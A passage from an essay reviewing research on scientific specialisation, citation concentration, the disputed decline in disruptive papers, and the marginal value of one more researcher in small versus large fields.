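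| Three in each of four fields, one field after another | 25% | 3 out of 11 |

Risha and colleagues would call the first two scientists specialists and the third a generalist. By Zeng and colleagues' measure, the second switches topics far more than the other two. If science gained scientists like the second and lost scientists like the third, specialisation and switching would both rise.

A constant number of topics is also little evidence of how broad those topics are. The method divides whatever a person has written into clusters, so a physicist who studied a single crystal for forty years could still have four. Zeng and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with the official subject codes of physics, which don't depend on the individual, and found the same patterns. They could do that only for people who started publishing after 1985. A physicist who moved to biology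 would also stop appearing in the data, which come from the American Physical Society's physics journals.

*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) makes the related criticism that studies that count switches treat short and long moves alike. Studies that measure how far researchers move suggest that most moves are short. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's summary of its research, *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017), reports that few scientists move away from their original focus, and those who do move gradually and take favourite topics with them. Modern physicists may be switching more often among a few neighbouring topics.

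### Narrower citation

Citations are another clue to how widely researchers read. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, the sociologist James Evans (2008) compared citations with when journals went online. As more back issues became available online, authors cited newer articles and concentrated their citations on fewer articles and journals. Evans suggested that people who browse printed volumes come across things they weren't looking for, whereas people who search online and follow links quickly reach work their colleagues already think is important.

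Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) disputed this in *The Decline in the Concentration of Citations, 1900–2007*. They found that citations had spread over a larger share of papers. The two results could both be right, because Evans estimated the effect of putting journals online, while Larivière and his colleagues described the overall trend. Online access might have slowed the spread of citations while other causes drove it.

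Concentrated citation may also not indicate specialisation. If every researcher retreated to a different narrow topic, each would cite different papers, and citations across the field would spread out. We would expect citations to concentrate if everybody read the same famous papers and little else, which is selective reading rather than specialisation.

### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

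All these studies follow trends over decades in which many things changed at the same time. The end of the Soviet Union came closer to an experiment. The Soviet government had barred its mathematicians from travelling, publishing abroad or reading foreign journals without permission. Soviet mathematicians were much further ahead in some subfields than in others, and around 1990 their results became available abroad almost at once. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet colleague, who told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

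Agrawal and colleagues compared the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest, such as partial differential equations, with those where they had been weakest, such as commutative rings. Their working paper, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, covers publications from 1970 to 2010 and excludes any with a Soviet author. In the three strongest Soviet subfields, the average number of authors rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards. In the three weakest, it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. The gap in team size between the two groups had been stable for twenty years before 1990, then began to widen. After adjusting for other differences, Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the new knowledge made teams about 8% larger than they would have been otherwise.

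To measure specialisation, they counted the subject codes under which each mathematician had published in the previous five years. After 1990 this number fell by 7% in the Soviet-dominated subfields relative to the others. But when they followed the same individuals over time, the relative fall was only about 1% and barely distinguishable from chance. Among junior mathematicians, measured five years after their first paper, the relative fall was 6%.

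This is the clearest evidence that specialisation spreads through newcomers. Mathematicians who had already trained when the new material arrived hardly narrowed, but those who started afterwards were noticeably narrower than their predecessors. This pattern makes sense if breadth depends mostly on what people learn as students, as it does in Jones's model, and it agrees with Risha and colleagues' suggestion that established scientists rarely change their style.

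Competition from Soviet emigrants remains the main rival explanation. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that Americans whose research overlapped with the emigrants' became less productive, and researchers might respond to such competition by teaming up as well as by narrowing their work. Agrawal and colleagues therefore examined Japan, which received the new ideas but very few of the emigrants. In Japanese journals, teams in the Soviet-dominated subfields also grew by about 7% more than teams in other subfields. The effect was at least as large in the less prominent journals, where foreigners would have had less reason to publish. The published article also reports that the effect was unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived nearby.

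That is good evidence that new knowledge enlarged teams. The Japanese comparison did not cover specialisation, though, so competition could still explain some of the narrowing. The effect on teams also lost statistical significance when Agrawal and colleagues ranked all 33 subfields of mathematics by Soviet strength, instead of comparing the top ones with the rest, although it remained significant in the Japanese journals.

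They roughly estimate that the new knowledge accounts for about 24% of the growth of teams in the subfields it affected most. The share may be lower in particle physics, where researchers also need teams to build accelerators, than in mathematics, which requires hardly any equipment. Results that arrive suddenly may also be harder to absorb than the same number arriving steadily. The mathematicians of 1990 had to learn from translated papers, whereas researchers in a field that doubles every 14 years have time to write textbooks.

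### Who does better when a field speeds up

In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used the same episode to study whether specialising helps researchers perform better. They compared the performance of specialists and generalists in mathematics before and after the Soviet results arrived. Generalists did better where knowledge was changing slowly, but specialists gained the advantage where it began to change quickly.

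Their explanation, quoted by Roberto (2018) in *Generalists vs. Specialists*, is that specialists in slow fields, such as mining, may run out of new ideas, while generalists can borrow some from elsewhere. Specialists in fast fields have no shortage of new ideas, but results have to be understood before they can be used, and that is easier for someone who follows only one area. A specialist can also read more of a fast field. A generalist who divides 250 papers a year equally between two fields reads 125 in each, which might be plenty if both publish little but leaves the generalist far behind if one suddenly publishes 800.

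If this holds outside mathematics, researchers in a rapidly growing field have a reason to specialise even before they fall far behind, and generalists should last longest in slow-moving fields. But a field can publish more papers without changing quickly, and a thousand papers that apply a familiar method to new cases would leave a generalist no worse off. The Soviet mathematicians also brought competition as well as ideas, so generalists may have suffered partly because they had to compete with experts. Teodoridis and colleagues tested for both causes.

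### The price of changing direction

Specialised researchers are at a disadvantage when they change fields. Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields* summarises an analysis by Ryan Hill and colleagues of 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015. When scientists changed fields, their work in the new field had much less impact. This happened in every field and at every career stage, and the penalty has grown over time.

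A growing burden of knowledge would explain why the penalty has increased, but there are other possible explanations. Readers may ignore a paper by someone they have never heard of, however good it is. Scientists may also tend to move when they have run out of ideas. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues suggest that physicists who switched often early in their careers and published less overall may have kept moving because they found nothing they could do well.

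In *The Elasticity of Science*, Kyle Myers (2020) examined how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes invites applications for research on a specified topic, and Myers looked at who applied and how far the topic was from their earlier work. He found that scientists needed a substantial amount of expected funding to change direction even slightly. He also estimated that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants were more productive, which might more than offset the extra cost.

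This means that established researchers elsewhere won't easily move to a growing field's new topics. Newcomers, who have nothing to unlearn and no reputation to lose, will have to take up many of them. That would produce the pattern found among mathematicians, in which younger researchers became more specialised while older ones changed little.

### What specialisation costs science

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang (2014) describe the drawbacks of specialisation in *Specialized Science*. They accept that it makes research more efficient, and that specialists can set common standards and do more rigorous experiments. But they compare specialised fields to medieval guilds, whose members decide who may join and what counts as good work. A small group of experts can gain a monopoly over its subject. The work may become monotonous, and researchers lose touch with relevant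 discoveries in neighbouring fields. Microbiologists have tended to specialise by organism, even though many questions concern several organisms.

Casadevall and Fang also think specialists are worse at judging other people's work. A hiring committee whose members can't follow a candidate's papers may look instead at which journals published them. Casadevall and Fang suggest this is one reason scientists rely so heavily on the impact factor, a measure of how often, on average, other papers cite a journal's articles. They are arguing from experience, and most of the harms they describe would be hard to measure.

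Risha and colleagues compared teams made up only of generalists with teams made up only of specialists, among teams that covered several fields. They used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing its sources. The generalist teams had 31% higher odds of producing a paper in the top 5% for disruption, after allowing for team size, year of publication and how long the members had been publishing. Lin and colleagues found that generalists late in their careers were about as likely to write such papers as specialists at the start of theirs.

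But generalists may not produce more disruptive papers overall, even if each paper is more likely to be disruptive, because they publish less. Someone who writes two papers a year, each with a 6% chance of being disruptive, will produce fewer disruptive papers on average than someone who writes four with a 4% chance each. The comparison over whole careers also includes only people who published for at least 40 years, and generalists who manage that may be exceptionally able. The index might also favour generalists. A newcomer to a field may cite sources that its regular members don't know, and if those members later cite the newcomer's paper but not its sources, the paper will look disruptive.

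Researchers who study topic switching give scientists opposite advice. Zeng and colleagues found that the physicists with the most citations per paper switched topics less than others at every stage of their careers, and they recommend that funders encourage young scientists to stay with their current topics. Lin and colleagues recommend supporting people who move between fields. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group defines success. Staying with the same topics seems to help scientists write papers that colleagues cite, while moving between fields is associated with papers that replace earlier work.

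*Should We Train Scientific Generalists?* (2014) proposes a compromise in which a limited number of researchers would study several other subjects at graduate level in addition to their ordinary specialised training. Anderson's model supports the idea that a group can benefit from having some generalists even when each member would do better to specialise. However, generalists might be less useful as go-betweens than one would hope, because Lin and colleagues found that they write a larger share of their papers alone and tend to choose other generalists when they do collaborate.

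## Do large fields take up new ideas more slowly?

Researchers can each read only a small part of their field without much harm, as long as the most important new work still reaches everyone. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that new work is unlikely to reach everyone once a field publishes very many papers a year. They find that the *canon*, the small set of works that most of a field's papers cite, changes much less in large fields than in small ones. They have good evidence that researchers in large fields concentrate on papers that are already famous. It is harder to show that this slows a field down, partly because nobody has a reliable way to measure new ideas.

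### How a flood of papers could protect the old ones

A reviewer with too many papers to judge each on its merits has to sort them quickly, and an easy way to do that is to ask which well-known work each one resembles. A paper that resembles nothing familiar is then likely to get a bad review or no readers. Authors who realise this will present their work as an extension of a famous paper, and may avoid ideas that they can't present in this way. Each new paper then adds to the citation counts of papers that are already famous.

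Chu and Evans also think that new ideas hinder each other's spread, and they compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall one at a time and the pile settles in between, a single grain will occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile. If the sand pours down, many small slides interfere with each other and none gets far. Similarly, a good paper in a slow field can spread over several years from a few readers to their colleagues, whereas in a fast field the colleagues have moved on to newer work before they hear about it.

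### Citations in small and large fields

Chu and Evans tested these ideas on the Web of Science database, which divides research into 241 subjects such as oncology and applied physics. They used 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, and measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year.

In larger fields, the most-cited papers receive a larger share of citations. The table shows these shares in electrical and electronic engineering as the field grew.

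| Papers a year | Top 0.1% of papers | Top 1% | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

This can be true even though Larivière, Gingras and Archambault found that citations had spread over a larger share of papers. If papers that would once have had no citations now get one or two, citations reach more papers while the most cited 1% still pull further ahead.

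The list of most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the order of each field's top 50 papers in consecutive years using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in a field with 100,000.

Some of that rise would happen even if readers behaved the same way in both fields. Suppose the two leading papers in a small field attract 20 and 22 citations in an average year. Chance will move each total by four or five, so the papers will often swap places. In a field a hundred times larger, the same papers might attract 2,000 and 2,200 citations. Chance would move each of those totals by only about 45, so the papers would almost never swap places.

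Chance is a poorer explanation for what happens to papers just below the most cited. In fields with about 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers get as many citations each year as they did the year before, on average. For papers just outside the top 1%, yearly citations fall by about 17% a year, and for those below about the top 5%, they fall by nearly a quarter. At that rate, a paper just outside the top 1% that now gets 100 citations a year will get 39 a year in five years. In small fields, yearly citations to the most-cited papers fall almost as fast as citations to the rest.

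New papers that join the canon get there faster in large fields. Chu and Evans looked at papers from 1980 that eventually reached the top 0.1% of their field. They estimate that the typical successful paper took nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. That leaves little time for readers to discover a paper gradually through other people's references. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a similar change in computer vision, where the average time for leading papers to collect 100 citations fell from 1,100 days to 400. This is weaker evidence, because a field with more papers also produces more citations, which makes 100 easier to reach.

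Limited reading time may not be enough to keep a canon stable. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes a simulation in which each researcher could read 120 papers. When the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, the share each researcher could read fell from 60% to 15%. Citations became more unequal and a worse guide to quality, as Chu and Evans would expect. But citations also shifted more between papers, because the larger literature contained more excellent ones. If real canons are stable, something besides limited reading time must contribute, such as readers judging new papers by their resemblance to old ones.

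### Is it size or age?

Fields usually get bigger as they get older, so age might explain these patterns instead. A young field may try many approaches until it finds one that works, and its success may then attract more researchers. In that case the stable canon would have caused the growth. Chu and Evans say in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that they can't rule this out directly, but they doubt that a field's first canon could remain the best basis for research for many decades.

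Chu and Evans tried to separate the effect of a field's size from that of its age by comparing each field with itself at different sizes, while adjusting for the year. Ten times as many papers raised the rank correlation of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing did. Growth from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would therefore raise it by about 0.18. The unadjusted difference between fields of those sizes is 0.49, so size accounts for little more than a third of it. The exact share is uncertain because size and age rise together in most fields, but Chu and Evans found similar patterns in biochemistry and molecular biology, where the two are only loosely related.

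Their best evidence that size matters comes from individual authors in electrical and electronic engineering. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1%. The size of the field when an author entered it mattered far less. Established engineers changed what they cited as their field grew, whereas established mathematicians hardly specialised further when the Soviet results arrived. The engineers' change fits the idea that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on famous papers, because everyone in a crowded field is overloaded at the same time.

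*Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) examined leading AI conferences from 2015 to 2024 and found that additional papers brought diminishing returns in impact in most research areas, though not in theoretical work. But AI research grew rapidly over those ten years, which makes the effect of size even harder to separate from that of time, so these data can't settle the question.

### Why a canon might deserve to last

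A 1976 article on how to measure small amounts of protein with a dye has been the most-cited article in molecular biology every year since 1982. Biologists have good reason to keep citing a method that works, and Chu and Evans admit that molecular biology is hardly stagnant.

A stable canon may mean that a field has found something true or useful. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) cites a survey by Krauss of 761 major breakthroughs, virtually all of which built on earlier work instead of overthrowing it. If science normally advances this way, a field could make rapid progress while citing the same foundations for decades. We can't tell from citation counts whether a canon has lasted because it is right or because nobody had time to consider the alternatives.

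Chu and Evans reply that research now takes much more money and effort to produce similar gains, and they ask whether scientists are missing better ideas because they are stuck in overworked areas. But a growing burden of knowledge would also make progress require more money and effort, as Jones's model predicts, even if readers considered every new idea fairly.

New ideas might also be spreading within groups smaller than the subjects Chu and Evans measured. If oncology consists of dozens of invisible colleges, or informal research communities, each could replace its own leading papers every few years while the 50 most-cited papers in oncology as a whole stayed the same. Those 50 might mostly describe shared methods. Chu and Evans accept that progress may happen in smaller groups, but point out that journals, departments and reading lists follow much the same divisions as their 241 subjects.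 An idea that matters to the whole of oncology would still have to spread across all its invisible colleges.

### How the disruption index works

Chu and Evans also used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. It should be high when a paper makes the work before it unnecessary. To calculate it, researchers take the papers that appear in the following years, often five, and sort them into three groups:

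$$D = \frac{N_F - N_B}{N_F + N_B + N_R}$$

Here $N_F$ is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, $N_B$ is the number that cite both, and $N_R$ is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The index runs from −1 to 1. The table shows two imaginary papers, and what happens if a database loses the second one's list of references.

| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper B without its references |
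|---|---|---|---|
| Cite only the new paper ($N_F$) | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Cite both ($N_B$) | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Cite only its references ($N_R$) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Disruption index | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1 |

Most papers that cite paper A do not cite its references, while most papers that cite paper B also cite B's references. If the database has no references for paper B, it cannot show that anyone cites them, so all seven papers that cite B move into the first row. Any paper without recorded references therefore gets the highest possible score as soon as it is cited.

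When the data are complete, the index does seem to distinguish disruptive papers from developmental ones. In *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025), twenty scientists nominated 190 papers that they considered either disruptive or developmental. The disruptive papers averaged 0.215, which is in the top 2% of all papers, and the developmental ones averaged −0.011. But the scientists presumably chose clear cases, so the index may be much less reliable for ordinary papers.

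Chu and Evans found that 49% of papers have a disruption score above zero in a field with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 27% in a field with 10,000 and 13% in one with 100,000. Across the same three field sizes, the share of papers among the most disruptive 5% in all fields falls from 8.8% to 3.6% to 0.6%.

Although the share of highly disruptive papers falls as a field grows, their number still rises. A field with 1,000 papers a year produces 88 of them, and a field with 100,000 produces 600. A hundred separate fields of 1,000 papers would produce 8,800, but the larger field still has more new directions to choose from than a single small one. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) has a similar problem with a different measure, which is whether papers open up gaps in the network of scientific concepts. The share of papers that do so varies between fields, but much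 of that variation comes from differences in the denominator.

A large field can also lower the index without any change in how new ideas spread. Suppose that 30 later papers, rather than three, cite paper A's references but not paper A itself, because many more people now work on the subject. Paper A's score drops from 0.3 to 0.08, although its readers cite it exactly as before. The score is still above zero, so this effect can't explain the fall from 49% to 13%. Longer reference lists might explain some of that fall, because a paper with 60 references gives later authors more chances to cite one of them than a paper with ten.

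### The dispute over declining disruption

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made the index famous in 2023 with *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, which analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. According to Curry and Waltman's *Disruption eruption* (2026), average scores fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, to nearly zero. More than 300 media outlets covered the result, and politicians cited it in debates about research funding.

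Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed missing references for much of the decline. A bug in plotting software had hidden almost a million papers with a score of exactly 1 from one of the original charts, although Park and colleagues had included them in their averages. Holst and colleagues used a free database, SciSciNet, because the Web of Science isn't open. In SciSciNet, 97% of the papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references. They checked 100 such papers at random and found that 93 did have references. Databases are more likely to lack references for older papers, so the average score would fall as record-keeping improved, even if science stayed the same. When they left out scores of 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became smaller for patents.

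*Nature* published a version of this critique on 12 August 2026, together with a reply. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) argue that their critics used poor data. A fifth of the works they could check in SciSciNet were not research, and the critics' sample included 26 Dr. Seuss books, which cite no other works. Park and colleagues also looked up the critics' 100 papers in the Web of Science. Of the 48 they found, 45 had their references recorded correctly, and the other three were works that the original study had excluded.

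Park and colleagues then left out every work without references and still found a decline. In the critics' database, average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. In the Web of Science, it fell by 0.082 in a regression that adjusted for missing references, roughly the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

Both sides have run much the same regression and drawn opposite conclusions from it. Holst and colleagues say that a fall of 0.082 looks almost flat on a scale from −1 to 1. But most papers score so close to zero that a change of 0.082 would lift the median paper to the 93rd percentile. Park and colleagues conclude from this that the fall is important. This clustering near zero also means a small bias in the index could look like a major change in science.

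Citation inflation could be such a bias. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that the growth of the literature distorts the index, since there is always more to cite. The Economist reports that, after reanalysing the data, they claimed disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. In the preprint, they add that Macher and colleagues found many patent citations missing from the 2023 data, and that disruption rose in several areas of technology once these citations were restored.

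Park and colleagues say that nearly 100 other studies have found declining disruption. Many of these use the same index, so they may share its faults. The more convincing ones analyse the words in papers and patents, or how often new firms displace old ones, rather than citations. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, the critics don't claim that science is becoming more groundbreaking. Their paper's published title says only that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline. I think there probably was a decline, but a much smaller one than 90%. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, reports that the two sides haven't fully resolved the dispute but may be moving towards a compromise.

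The dispute also affects Chu and Evans, because fields were generally smaller in the decades when references are most often missing. They took their disruption scores from earlier work by Lingfei Wu and colleagues. If those scores include papers with missing references, small fields will look more disruptive than they were. Chu and Evans's results on citation shares, rankings and the rise of new papers are more reliable because they don't use the index.

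Even if disruption has really declined, larger fields may not be the cause. A study of 12.5 million scientists by Haochuan Cui and others, described in Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* (2026), found that people produce less disruptive work as they age. An ageing workforce could therefore make science less disruptive even if no field grew. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject that study's measure altogether. Park and colleagues also mention several studies that found rising disruption in young or fast-moving fields, including AI, which has grown enormously. If those results are right, a field can grow quickly without becoming less disruptive.

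### Small teams and small fields

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, used the disruption index to compare small and large teams across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Small teams tended to disrupt earlier work, while large teams tended to develop recent and popular ideas. The same people produced more disruptive work in small teams than in large ones, so the result doesn't just reflect who joins which team.

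This result also depends on the index. Petersen and colleagues report discrepancies in the index once they allow for citation inflation. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), which re-examines the effect of team size, points out that several versions of the index are defensible and may give different answers.

The finding also isn't evidence about small fields, because a field's size doesn't determine the size of its teams. A field of 600 people could consist of 600 researchers who work alone or 60 teams of ten. Mathematics is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, yet papers in the subfields that Agrawal and colleagues studied had fewer than two authors on average. A small field might consist of a few large groups that share an expensive instrument.

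The two kinds of growth may still be connected. If Jones is right that people form larger teams when there is more to learn, and Wu and colleagues are right that larger teams disrupt less, a field could become less disruptive as its knowledge accumulates, even if its members had time to read every paper. The regressions in Chu and Evans's supplement don't adjust for team size, so larger teams could account for some of the apparent effect of field size.

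## Is one person's work worth more when few others share the problem?

Chu and Evans's results are about whole fields, but a researcher choosing a problem needs to know what one more person would add to it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took up quantum computing when only a handful of people worked on it, says that a field that is fun with 50 people may be overcrowded with 5,000. "People get squeezed into tiny boxes, pursuing tiny dreams," he says. In his view, they feel more competition even if each has more resources, and they become less willing to help each other.

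Issa Rice quotes this remark and applies it to AI safety in *Is AI safety no longer a scenius?* (2021), a page on Rice's wiki, Issawiki. *Scenius* is the musician Brian Eno's word for the creative power of a small, closely connected community. Rice thinks AI safety had many features of a scenius until about 2013, when volunteers did almost all of the work, but had become professional and prestigious by 2021. More people have tried to join the field since then. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*.

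The claim that work is worth more in a small field could mean that it adds more, that it gets more attention, or that it feels more useful to the researcher. Any of these could be true without the others. Someone might make an important discovery that nobody notices for twenty years, or feel indispensable in a tiny field that is making no progress.

### What one more researcher adds

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have a standard way of estimating *marginal value*, which is what one more researcher or paper adds, given those already there. They multiply three quantities:

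$$\frac{\text{value}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

The value of one more person's work on a problem depends on the problem's importance, its tractability and its *neglectedness*, or how few resources it already receives. One more person is a 2% increase in a field of 50, but only a 0.02% increase in a field of 5,000. If importance and tractability are the same at both sizes, the extra person is worth a hundred times as much in the smaller field.

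The assumption that tractability stays the same is equivalent to assuming logarithmic returns. Every doubling of the field then adds the same amount of value, however large the field already is. If $n$ is the number of researchers and $k$ is a constant,

$$V(n) = k \ln n + \text{constant}, \qquad V'(n) = \frac{k}{n}$$

Growth from 50 researchers to 5,000 adds as much value as growth from one researcher to 100.

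Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, predicts this pattern for areas that contain many different problems. The reasoning starts with a single problem of unknown difficulty. If the problem could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with each tenfold range equally likely, then increasing the total effort from 10 researcher-years to 100 gives a 25% chance of a solution. The next 25% takes another 900 researcher-years, and the 25% after that takes another 9,000. Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to areas with many problems, using a research field as the main example. Researchers solve the easy problems early on, so those who join later have harder ones to work on.

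Returns could also diminish much faster. In *More on funding* (Nielsen, 2007), Nielsen doubts that physics laboratories deserve much credit for the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee invented at CERN, because some student would probably have started it soon afterwards. On this view, a discovery is worth only the time by which it comes sooner. Imagine that everyone in a field is racing for the same result, which one person working alone would take 1,000 years to find on average. If each searches independently, $n$ people find it in $1000/n$ years on average, and one more person saves

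$$\frac{1000}{n(n+1)} \text{ years}$$

Adding one person to the 50 already working on a problem brings the result forward by nearly five months, compared with about 21 minutes when 5,000 are already working on it.

But that is true only if there is nothing else worth finding. If another equally good problem is always available, 5,000 people will finish one every 73 days, and each person will add a thousandth of a discovery a year whatever the size of the field. So the value of one more researcher depends less on how many there already are than on how quickly good problems run out.

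### How the hundredfold drop could fail

The table compares how much value one more researcher adds in a field of 5,000 and in a field of 50, under different assumptions about how total value grows.

| Total value grows with | Marginal value at 5,000 compared with 50 |
|---|---|
| The logarithm of $n$ | 1/100 |
| The square root of $n$ | 1/10 |
| $n$ | The same |
| $n^{1.2}$ | 2.5 times as much |

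*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard. Each hour of hauling removes about as much as the last, however many people are already at work. Some research is like this. If a thousand species need cataloguing, the hundredth cataloguer may be as useful as the tenth.

Returns can even increase as more work is done. The Global Priorities Project, which published Cotton-Barratt's series, considers a task with a predictable, repetitive part of difficulty 1,000 and another part of unknown difficulty. The first 999 units of work achieve nothing by themselves, so a group that can manage only 500 would waste its time unless others joined later. The Human Genome Project involved 2,400 scientists in six countries, according to its leader, Francis Collins. It is hard to believe that the first 50 would have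 been a hundred times more valuable without the rest.

A shared tool can cancel out the effect of crowding. If someone writes software that makes everyone in a field 1% more productive, that is like adding half a researcher to a field of 50, or 50 researchers to a field of 5,000. With logarithmic returns, each researcher added to the larger field is worth a hundredth as much as one added to the smaller field, so the software has the same value in both. The same goes for a good textbook, or for finding a mistake in a result that everyone relies on.

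Some of the value of early work comes from the people who join the field later, as Nielsen's own career shows. He wrote a textbook on quantum computing with Isaac Chuang, whom he got to know in 1996 at a six-month workshop that almost everyone in the field attended at some point. He told David Zierler in *Michael Nielsen* (2022), an interview for Caltech, that the book had received about 50,000 citations. It could never have had so many readers if the field had stayed small. He also thinks it would have been the wrong book two years earlier, before the field's basic ideas had matured. Nielsen and Chuang also discovered quantum gate teleportation, a technique they thought so minor that they almost didn't publish it. Other physicists later developed it into something important.

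Latecomers can also use tools that the pioneers didn't have. Nielsen told Zierler that he had underestimated how much quantum computing would gain from the semiconductor industry, whose factories had cost trillions of dollars. An engineer who joined the field in 2022 may have been able to build devices that nobody could have built in 1996.

Finally, the problem may become more important. If a field grows 20-fold while its problem becomes 30 times more important, one more researcher is worth 50% more, even with logarithmic returns. This matters for Rice's example. Someone who thought in 2013 that dangerous AI was a century away, and now thinks it is a few years away, could reasonably believe that an extra researcher is worth more today, even though the field is more crowded. A field's growth may even be a sign that its problem has become more important, if people join for that reason.

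A problem may also be neglected because there is nothing useful to do about it. Hardly anyone works on teleporting people, since the laws of physics might forbid it. In *Michael Nielsen on visualizations, biological systems, and making a new science*, Nielsen suggested to Devon Zuegel that the nineteenth century was too early for the field of computing. Charles Babbage and others asked excellent questions and had a fair amount of support, but could make only a little progress.

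### Falling output per researcher

If returns diminish, output per researcher should fall as science grows. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) describes a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists that compared the number of researchers with economy-wide productivity growth. Growth has been fairly steady while the number of researchers has multiplied, so by this measure each researcher has become about 25 times less productive over ninety years. In *The Research Funding “Crisis”* (Nielsen, 2007), Nielsen guessed that the world had spent at least 1,000 times as much on fundamental research in the second half of the twentieth century as in the first, and wondered whether it had learned even as much as in the first half.

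Economists disagree about how to interpret such figures. An essay published by the OECD discusses crop yields, whose growth slowed from 1.5% a year to 1.0% while research effort stayed constant. Bloom and his colleagues would call this a sign that ideas are getting harder to find. Others point out that yields kept rising by the same absolute amount. If a field produces 100 tonnes, an extra 1.5 tonnes a year is 1.5% growth, but at 150 tonnes the same increase is 1%. Whether the scientists have become less productive depends on whether progress is better measured in tonnes or in percentages.

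*science is getting harder* provides similar evidence that doesn't depend on economic growth, using data on the papers for which scientists won Nobel prizes. Before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to work published in the previous twenty years, but by 2015 the share was close to 50%. Recent work seems less able to compete with older work for the prize, though the prize committees may simply have a longer backlog of work to recognise.

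Even if output per researcher has fallen, crowding may not be the reason. The burden of knowledge and a shortage of easy discoveries would also reduce it, and neither would go away if half of the researchers left. The biologist Sydney Brenner, who chose to study a worm when nobody else was studying it, had trouble separating crowding from a shortage of easy discoveries in his own career. In *The effect of competition in science* (Brenner), he says it could be argued that he left fields when the competition got hot, then adds that perhaps he left when the science got cool.

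### Too many rivals, or one too powerful

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in America is better evidence about crowding, because it added competitors for reasons unrelated to the state of American mathematics. Borjas and Doran report in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) that the Americans who became less productive were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. They report in *Cognitive Mobility* that Americans tended to move away from the areas that received many émigrés.

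This shows that crowding can seriously hurt the researchers who face it. It is weaker evidence that additional mathematicians contribute little, because universities have a limited number of posts and journals a limited number of pages. If a department hires a Russian instead of an American, its output may hardly change, even though both would have done valuable work if it had hired both. Some Americans may also have published less because the Soviets had already solved their problems, which would have hurt those Americans but benefited mathematics.

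The episode is also weak evidence about fields of 50 people. American mathematics was already large, and the newcomers were experienced researchers who all arrived within a few years. Students who join a small field gradually, and bring new money and posts with them, might have a very different effect.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied the opposite case, in which a field loses somebody. For *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), they compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research with those of similar scientists who had lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the subfield, while other people published 8% more. These additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many of their authors were new to the subfield.

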